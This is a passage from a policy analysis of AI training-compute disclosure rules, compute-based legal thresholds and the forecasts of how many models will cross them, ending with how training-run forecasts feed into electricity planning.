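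These reports should have included at least one run, that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained in mid-2024. It used about twice the compute that triggered the reporting requirement. If OpenAI reported as the order required, officials knew about the run months before the model's release. They could also have learned that it used only about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, compared with the hundredfold increase between earlier generations. The public can't check this, because the Defense Production Act, under which the reports were required, makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information collected under it.

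### The quarterly reports that never started

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports routine. A company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to start one within six months. The same would have applied to large computing clusters. The department would then have sent the company questions about its plans, security and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

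The six-month window was the most useful part of the proposal for forecasting, because it covered runs that a company had decided on but not begun and was short enough to leave out vague ambitions. The department took public comments until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order behind the proposal.

### The European Union's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act has the only notification duty now in force that can apply before training starts. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show this, which in practice means an estimate of the model's training compute.

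The word "learning" is ambiguous, and a developer might say that it knows a run's size only when the run is nearly over. But the act's preamble says that large runs take considerable planning and an allocation of computing resources in advance, so developers can know the size before training ends. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say developers should make the estimate before the main pretraining run begins. The guidelines accept either the parameter formula or the hardware formula and allow an error of 30%, much less than Epoch AI's "confident" grade allows.

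The notice still has weaknesses as a source for forecasts. The duty applies to models for the European market, so a developer that trains a model for internal use, or hasn't decided where to sell it, may argue that it doesn't have to give notice yet. The act also doesn't require regular updates on plans, so the Commission could receive an estimate and hear nothing more if the developer later doubled the length of the run. Developers must document training compute and training time, but the Commission sees this documentation only on request.

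### What California and New York ask for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers once they start training a model on which they intend to use more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the law does not require developers to tell the state that they have started training or how much compute they will use.

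The disclosures that the law does require come later. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The largest developers also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries could alert officials to a powerful model before its release, but only after the developer has trained it and begun using it.

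Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act uses training compute to decide which models it covers but doesn't require developers to report planned runs. When it takes effect in January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

### Testing finished models by agreement

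Governments have also gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

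Testers learn things that outsiders cannot, such as how a model behaves with some of its safeguards removed. But they need a model to test, so the developer has already used most or all of the training compute by the time they start. They also don't need to know how much compute the developer used.

The Trump administration created a larger arrangement of this kind in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order is mainly about cybersecurity, which helps explain why it relies on tests of what models can do. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* describes a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which developers would deal with the government before releasing a frontier model. The National Security Agency runs the classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).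 Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) reports that the government would have up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to the text. Even if the text includes a request for advance notice of training, grid planners, state lawmakers and most of Congress cannot benefit from it, because they do not know what to ask for.

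Critics also doubt that the framework is voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes, and Just Security argues that mandatory licensing of this kind would need a basis in statute. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) lists two interventions within weeks of the order. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small set of American companies at the government's request.

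A developer that fears being asked to hold back its model has a reason to tell governments as little and as late as the law allows.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the four layers of checks that each company promised:

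- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes any problems.

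None of the four requires companies to tell the government about a training run, before or after it starts. The first layer applies during training, so an external auditor checking those controls might well learn about a run in progress, but the auditor's findings go to the company's board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, but they did not promise to share their training plans.

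Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Such a committee could ask companies for their plans, but the accord doesn't oblige them to answer. The accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense over time, but those steps don't include advance notice of training runs.

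### When each arrangement would have covered Astra

The table shows when the government would have received its first notice of GPT-6 Astra under each arrangement, if OpenAI began training the model on 1 March 2026 and had planned the run for at least six months. The start date is a guess based on Sam Altman's remark of 12 March.

| Arrangement | Latest date for first notice | Time before release |
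|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's 2024 proposal | 15 October 2025 | 10½ months |
| EU AI Act | Mid-March 2026 | 5½ months |
| Executive Order 14409, if OpenAI took part | Early August 2026 | Up to 30 days |
| California's law | 3 September 2026 | None |
| White House accord | No notice | None |

The date for the EU assumes that OpenAI made its estimate just before training, as expected under the guidelines. If OpenAI knew earlier that Astra would pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which is likely for a company planning a run almost 100 times that size, the notice would have been due earlier.

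### What the bills in Congress would add

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which Congress has passed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act leaves out binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, which would involve the government before launch but not necessarily before training.

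The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go furthest by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly kept resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants since the late 1970s.

An evaluator based at OpenAI could learn things that satellite images can't show, such as how many of the company's chips its researchers have reserved for the next run, for how long, and what the smaller test runs have found. Forecasters most need this information because they have estimated chip supplies well but misjudged how developers would use them. Whether evaluators would see it depends on their legal powers. Someone whose job is to test finished models might never attend the meeting where managers allocate next year's compute. Evaluators who spend a long time at one company may also adopt its staff's views.

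Most of the draft's measures, including possible limits on capability growth, would start only 18 months after it became law. In that time, the computing power used for the largest training run would grow about fivefold if it kept tripling each year, as it has recently, and about elevenfold if it returned to its longer-run pace of fivefold a year.

Two other 2026 bills would mainly reveal risks and failures. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as combining transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform congressional leaders after a serious incident. None of these measures requires developers to give notice of planned training.

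### How governments look ahead without the figures

Governments lack reports from developers, so they commission forecasts and scenarios that rely largely on public data. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support. The 2026 edition, published in February, treats three paths to 2030 as plausible. AI progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its present rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

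Earlier editions were more specific about compute. The interim report of May 2024 projected that, if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models of 2023. The full report of January 2025 projected about 100 times as much by 2026 and 10,000 times as much by 2030. Astra used about 19 times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest run of 2023. The January 2025 projection for 2026 was therefore about five times the actual figure, and the low end of the May 2024 range was about double it. Private forecasters who extended the same trend made similar errors.

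The resemblance is unsurprising, because the projections drew on Epoch AI's data and analysis. An official who consults both the international report and Epoch AI's website will mostly see the same evidence. If a secret run is missing from Epoch AI's database, official projections based on that database will miss it too.

Some official studies describe scenarios instead of making numerical forecasts. In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science drew up five scenarios for AI in 2030. They differ in how capable AI systems become, who controls them, how safe they are, how widely people use them and how far countries cooperate. In one, "AI Disappoints", progress falls short of expectations, while in others advanced systems cause severe disruption. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published similar scenarios in 2026, in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

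Scenarios help officials check whether a policy would still work if growth were much slower or faster than expected. For instance, a law that depends on training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP remaining rare would work in the OECD's stalled scenario but not in the others. But the scenarios come without probabilities, so a ministry cannot use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for each one.

Privileged access has improved governments' forecasts of capabilities more than their forecasts of compute. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published trends from its tests of more than 30 frontier models. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided had been doubling about every eight months. The institute could measure this without knowing how much compute the models had used.

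### The case for earlier disclosure

A short report from a developer would remove most of the uncertainty about the size of its next training run. Even if outsiders knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had, the possible sizes would span an almost tenfold range. If OpenAI reported how many chips the run would use, their type, the number format and the planned duration, only utilisation would remain uncertain, and the largest plausible run would be less than 1.7 times the smallest.

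Notice before training would give officials months to prepare, as well as a compute figure. A 30-day review leaves little time to design new tests or hire specialists for an unfamiliar model. Compute predicts a model's abilities poorly, though, and officials would still have to test the finished model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the AI industry and recommended a policy of "trust but verify". It also advised governments to update legal thresholds over time, or to replace the measure they are based on if necessary. A government can do that in good time only if it knows which training runs are coming. Yet the report's summary lists data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release and effects on society as the areas of opacity, and omits planned training compute. California's law, passed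 three months later, does not require developers to disclose it either.

The developers' most obvious objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI cited competition, along with safety, when it withheld GPT-4's training compute in 2023. Plans are even more valuable to competitors, because a rival that had learned in 2024 that OpenAI was about to favour reinforcement learning over larger pretraining runs could have copied the change months earlier.

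Confidential reporting would address much of the concern about exposing developers' plans, and a law can punish officials who leak, as the Defense Production Act does. Publishing industry-wide totals could still expose those plans, because there are only five frontier developers and each could subtract its own figure and make a good guess at the rest. Publishing the totals a year later would protect plans better and still let forecasters correct their data on past runs.

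A government file listing every large cluster, its planned work and how its model weights are protected would attract foreign spies. The locations and approximate power use of the largest clusters are less sensitive, because satellite images already show them. Details of how developers protect their weights are far more sensitive and add almost nothing to a compute forecast. A notice designed for forecasting could therefore leave them out, although the Commerce Department's proposal included them.

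Government secrecy can also leave developers unsure whether a review applies to them. To avoid this, Tech Policy Press suggests that officials publish a compute or capability screen but keep their detailed tests classified. Notices could work similarly, with public rules on who must report and confidential answers from developers.

Developers can also object that plans change. A report filed in early 2024 might have led officials to expect a much larger GPT-5 than the one OpenAI released. Developers might also overstate their plans to seem ahead of rivals, or delay reporting by describing runs as undecided. Some have listed their shares or plan to, so leaked news of a cancelled run could move markets.

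Quarterly updates would correct many of these errors. After two or three years, officials could also use the errors to calculate how often planned runs took place and how much their size changed, which nobody outside the companies can do now. A six-month window also keeps the errors smaller, because a developer that close to a run has usually secured the chips and is less free to change its plans.

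The notices would do little to improve forecasts several years ahead because their window is so short. At fivefold annual growth, the largest run grows by a factor of only 2.2 in six months. The notices could help a safety tester prepare for the next model, but they would come years too late for anyone deciding where to build a transmission line.

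## Compute thresholds in law and how many models they will catch

Several laws on advanced AI apply to models based on how much compute was used to train them. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York. The thresholds stay the same as training runs grow, so more models cross them each year. Regulators need to know how many more, because each one can add risk assessments to read and tests to check.

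### Thresholds in force, proposed and withdrawn

| Law or bill | Status, December 2026 | Threshold | What it triggers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | State legislature |
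| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California | State legislature |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Leaked in October | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulation as a frontier model | Not yet law |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced on 8 December | 10²⁵ FLOP, plus $1 billion a year in R&D spending | Limits on the use of compute for R&D | Not yet law |

EU law presumes that a model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP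 in September. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. Under the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the department is to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to the likelihood that more models will cross the threshold.

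New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. It replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

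Three earlier American thresholds failed or were short-lived. The 10²⁶ reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 lapsed with the order in January 2025. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued the same month, would have restricted exports of the weights of some models above 10²⁶, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. California's governor had vetoed another bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill included a training-cost threshold of $100 million, and a State Assembly committee had proposed letting a state body update the bill's definition of covered models from 2027.

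The two newest proposals use the lower threshold, 10²⁵. Anthropic had been circulating its draft to lawmakers before it leaked, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

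### Why a fixed threshold is a bet on training scale

When Biden signed his order in October 2023, the largest known model was GPT-4, at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, so the order's threshold of 10²⁶ covered no known model. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 passed that threshold in February 2025, before California adopted the same figure in September. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP, is at about nine times California's threshold and 94 times the EU's.

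For a developer behind the leader, the time left before its models cross a threshold is:

**years until a developer crosses = ln(threshold ÷ its largest run) ÷ ln(its yearly growth)**

Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the compute used in its developer's largest training runs grew fivefold a year, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after nine months and 10²⁶ after 2.2 years, in autumn 2027. At threefold growth, it would pass 10²⁶ a year later.

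Falling prices will also let smaller companies afford training runs that cross the thresholds. On the assumptions used earlier to price Astra, renting chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost $120–200 million in 2024. If a dollar keeps buying 49% more computing power each year, the same run will cost $11–18 million in 2030. The dollar threshold in SB 1047 would instead have exempted larger and larger models, because at that rate $100 million would buy about five times as much training compute in 2028 as in 2024.

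### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning published the first detailed forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, in April 2025. They estimated how much compute developers would use to train models each year, then divided it among models of different sizes. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, fitting the division to models released from 2017 to 2023.

Their calculation has four main inputs:

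- **Total AI compute** grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 6.3-fold growth in the historical data and 3.4-fold growth in Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, with three times as much weight on Dean's figure.
- **The share used to train released models** is 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
- **The largest run's share of that training compute** is between 5% and 50%, with a midpoint of about 16%. GPT-3's share in 2020 was 46%.
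- **The split between large and small models** follows past years, when about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Most of the rest went to models between a tenth and a hundredth of its size.

The program then draws models at random from each size range until it has used up the compute for that range. In 2023, for instance, training the notable models took 1.35×10²⁶ FLOP in total. The largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, took 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and models between 5×10²⁴ and 5×10²⁵ FLOP took 90% of the total.

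Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

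Each year adds more models than the one before, although the percentage growth slows. The median count above 10²⁵ FLOP rises by 32 in 2026 and by 48 in 2028.

The results depend on some subjective choices. Weighting the two growth rates equally raises the 2028 medians to 195 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 101 above 10²⁶. Assuming that smaller models get a much larger share of compute raises the medians to 359 and 113. This assumption affects the count above 10²⁵ more because that threshold will be far below the largest training runs by 2028, in the range of smaller models that the database covers worst.

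Kumar and Manning tested the model on 2020–2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This was to be expected, since the model's inputs came from the same years. The model also takes its training shares from Dean, who greatly overestimated how much of OpenAI's compute went into training. This probably matters less here than in Dean's own forecast. The model gives 23 AI models above 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, close to Epoch AI's count of 24, so its starting level is about right and the main risk is in how the training share changes afterwards.

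### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) appeared a month later and started from the largest training run instead of the total. It projected that run's size from spending on the computing cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then projected how many notable models developers would release each year and assumed that their training compute would be distributed relative to the largest run as it was in 2010–2024.

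The three scenarios differ in spending, in the number of models, and in how many of those models use more than 10% of the largest run's compute.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models close to the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP, start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
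| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP, 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year and the number of notable models growing 18% a year. Epoch AI lowered its spending figures after finding that an early version implied unreasonable electricity demand. Even so, training in the aggressive scenario would require about 700 gigawatts in 2030, seven times what Epoch AI expected all AI data centers to use, so it is better read as an upper limit.

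Epoch AI also tested a simplified version of its method on past data. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of 5 models across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These are fairer tests than Kumar and Manning's because the later models had no influence on the predictions.

### Why the two forecasts drift apart

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are similar: Kumar and Manning forecast 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI forecasts about 30. For the end of 2027, Kumar and Manning forecast 47 and Epoch AI forecasts 80, which is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's 90% interval.

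Much of the gap comes from how each forecast sets the number of models. Kumar and Manning limit the number to what the available compute can train, and they cut the share of compute for training in 2027 to leave more for other uses. In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of notable models grows on its own trend, and the whole distribution of their training compute shifts upwards as the largest run grows. By 2030, about half of the notable models released each year in that forecast exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

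Recent evidence favours the lower forecast. The compute used in the largest known training run has grown only about threefold a year since GPT-4, slower than in Epoch AI's median scenario, although undisclosed runs could explain some of the difference.

### How the forecasts compare with the latest counts

Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. That fits Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of the year. The count is uncertain, because only nine of the 33 estimates have Epoch AI's highest precision grade and six are no more than 20% above the threshold. Epoch AI calculated from the developer's statement that one of those six, Inflection-2.5, used 8.4×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. It still counted the model because Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier model known to have used 10²⁵ FLOP.

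The known number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is far below both forecasts. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and Astra exceeded this threshold. A speculative estimate would add Claude Opus 4 as a fifth, but Epoch AI's range for that model extends down to 5×10²⁵ FLOP. The low end of Kumar and Manning's interval for the end of 2026 is 12 models.

Undisclosed runs could close much of this gap. If each of the five frontier developers had trained two or three models above 10²⁶ FLOP, the total would be 10 to 15. A total of 30 would probably require several other companies to have reached that scale. Revised estimates can also change the count. Epoch AI's 2025 list put GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold, but the current estimate is 2.1×10²⁶.

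The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number that a law covers. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU does not regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and that video generators may fall outside its definition of general-purpose AI. But companies that modify a large model may take on legal duties themselves. EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the changes took more than a third of the original training compute. Epoch AI, by contrast, counts a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one model.

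Sacks is therefore right that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will cover many more models in time, but the forecasts don't support the claim that it will cover "most of Silicon Valley". Kumar and Manning expect 165 such models worldwide by the end of 2028, and many will come from the same few companies.

### Thresholds that move with the largest run

A law could instead cover any model trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest model so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months, then apply the rules to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that together run from 6 to 35. Raising the fraction to about a third would reduce the number caught to six to eight a year.

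The steady count follows from the assumptions. If models within a factor of ten of the largest take 90% of training compute, and a typical one is 0.32 times the size of the largest, then:

**models covered ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × the largest run's share of training compute)**

Total compute cancels out, so the count stays level however fast training compute grows. A share of 16% gives about 18 models, close to the forecast. A share of 50% gives 6, and a share of 5% gives 56. The actual count ranged from 7 to 19 between 2020 and 2023.

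By contrast, raising a fixed threshold tenfold only delays the growth in the number of models it catches. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, 81 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028, about as many as exceed 10²⁵ FLOP two years earlier.

A relative threshold set at a tenth of Astra's estimated compute would now be 9.4×10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as California's threshold. If the largest training run grew threefold a year, the relative threshold would reach about 8.5×10²⁶ FLOP by September 2028, far above California's.

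The main practical problem is that developers would need to know the size of a competitor's training run to know their own duties. If the regulator relied on Epoch AI's estimate of the largest run, the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of 3. A regulator with confidential figures could avoid this by publishing a new threshold each year. California's annual review could lead to something similar if the legislature acted on it.

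A relative threshold also stops covering new models of a given size once a competitor trains a much larger one. Kumar and Manning say the choice between a relative and an absolute threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. But a relative threshold makes sense if the aim is to examine new abilities when they first emerge.

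### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed shrinks by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. At those rates, abilities that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 10²⁵ after 1.4 to 3.9 years.

SB 27 would make the largest developers wait before using a new model for their own AI research, but would exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) object to this exemption, though they otherwise support the bill. They argue that a newly trained model under the limit can probably already beat the older, larger models that developers could still use. That would require very fast progress if the older models were as large as Astra. If the compute needed to match a given model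 fell threefold a year, matching Astra with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four years.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that better algorithms help large training runs too, so new abilities still tend to appear in the models trained with the most compute. This is a good reply if a law is meant to track the frontier, as California's legislature said its law was. The legislature also acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

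The objection is much stronger against a law meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability. The threshold in such a law would have to fall about threefold a year. A threshold meant to keep the number of covered models steady would have to rise three- to fivefold a year, as fast as the compute used in the largest training run. After two years the two thresholds would be 81 to 225 times apart, so no single schedule of updates could serve both purposes.

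### Post-training and inference

A model can also improve without a larger pretraining run. Ansari notes that the main threshold regimes don't count the compute used for inference, and cites Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model or use more compute to answer each question. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ FLOP of training if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

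Outsiders cannot say with confidence whether GPT-5 exceeded California's training compute threshold. It took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which used only about twice the threshold amount.

California counts the compute used in all stages of training, which includes reinforcement learning but not inference. This rule is also hard to apply in some cases, such as when a small model is trained on a large one's outputs. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of those outputs takes 3×10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every threshold in the table unless the larger model's compute also counts.

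Inference is less of a loophole for someone who wants to use a model at scale, because they need the extra compute again for every task. Ansari concludes that training compute remains useful for identifying potentially powerful models, but that regulators need other rules for how companies run them.

### Compute as a measure of risk

The most basic objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor predictor of harm, which is what regulators care about. Bommasani and colleagues note that compute varies greatly between text, image and other models, and does not reflect how widely people use a model or for what. Their report for California compares compute with other possible criteria.

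| Basis for a threshold | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the company | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models and catches large ones only trying out AI |
| Training compute | Before training | Weak link to risk |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust |
| Number of users | After release | Developers of open models may not know it |

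A major advantage of compute thresholds is that developers can estimate a model's compute before training it and prepare to comply. Outsiders with access to the data center may also be able to verify the amount used. Bommasani and colleagues warn against rules that let companies decide whether they are covered, because experience with an earlier New York law on AI suggests that many will decide they are not.

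They conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. The EU's rules are closer to this approach than California's. The EU's scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can consider test results, the size of the training data or whether a model has 10,000 registered business users. California's law combines compute with revenue, but it does not cover models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, however dangerous they are.

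A first filter should be set low, because regulators can clear a harmless model after closer examination, but that examination won't catch a model the filter missed. A low filter also gives regulators more work. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will release 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028, and their high-end forecast is 105.

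## Planning electricity supply and chip export rules

Lawmakers can amend a compute threshold that catches too many models, but mistakes in electricity planning and export control are harder to undo. Customers pay for a power line over decades whether or not anyone uses it, and a government can't recall chips that companies have already shipped. Officials in both areas have to act on forecasts of training scale, often before developers have decided how large their training runs will be.

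### From training compute to load at one site

A utility needs to know how much power a site will draw at its peak. For a site that hosts one training run, the hardware formula for training compute gives the answer:

**site power = training compute × power per chip ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds)**

Suppose a planner knew that a developer would carry out a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 11 times Astra's estimated size. The table starts from the worked example for Astra (Grace Blackwell chips, 16-bit arithmetic, 35% utilisation, 90 days) and changes one more assumption in each row. Power per chip includes a share of cooling and other equipment.

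| Assumptions | Power at one site |
|---|---|
| Same as for Astra | 3.3 GW |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.7 GW |
| Also 180 days instead of 90 | 0.8 GW |
| Also chips that do twice as much per watt | 0.4 GW |
| Also an even split across three sites | 0.14 GW |

A planner who knew the exact training compute could still be wrong about the local load by a factor of 24.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI on a forecast that avoids some of these guesses. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) starts from the power that recent runs drew and projects its growth:

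**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)**

If each year compute grows fourfold, and runs get 26% longer, and chips become 40% more efficient, then power grows 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold a year. EPRI and Epoch AI changed two of the historical rates for their forecast.

| Quantity | Past growth per year | Assumed growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
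| Training compute | 4.2× | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Energy efficiency of chips | 1.26–1.4× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Length of runs | 1.26–1.5× | 1.1–1.2× |
| Peak power of the largest runs | 2.2× | 2.6× (2.2–2.9) |

The higher efficiency figure applies if a switch to 8-bit arithmetic doubles efficiency over five years. Run length grows more slowly in the forecast because many runs already last about 100 days and competition limits how much longer they can get. The last row comes from a simulation that drew at random from these ranges, with the 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

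EPRI projects that the largest training run, which needed about 100 megawatts in early 2025, will need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. The top of the 2030 range is more than 1% of US generating capacity. EPRI considers it less likely than the rest of the range and did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

The forecast rises faster than the historical trend mainly because of this slower growth in run length. To keep compute growing at the same rate, developers would have to build bigger clusters. EPRI acknowledges that they might instead let compute grow more slowly, which is closer to what seems to have happened. The record for training compute has grown about threefold a year since GPT-4. With the midpoints of EPRI's other assumptions, that rate gives about 2.1 gigawatts in early 2030, half the low end of the range.

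Astra's cluster drew an estimated 226 megawatts. Growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from early 2025 would have meant 350–540 megawatts by the time OpenAI released the model. The forecast has therefore been too high so far, unless a developer has secretly trained a larger model. EPRI's forecast for data center sites was more accurate. Based on company plans, it expected sites to reach a gigawatt in 2026 or 2027, and Colossus 2 did so in 2026.

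### Training sites and inference sites

The forecast for sites matters more to a utility than the forecast for individual training runs. A run ends after a few months, but the site usually keeps drawing power because its chips are too expensive to leave idle. EPRI notes that Amazon's 2.2-gigawatt campus for Anthropic could be used to train smaller models or serve customers if a single giant run proves unnecessary. Companies may also build sites larger than any run they have planned so that they can do a larger one later.

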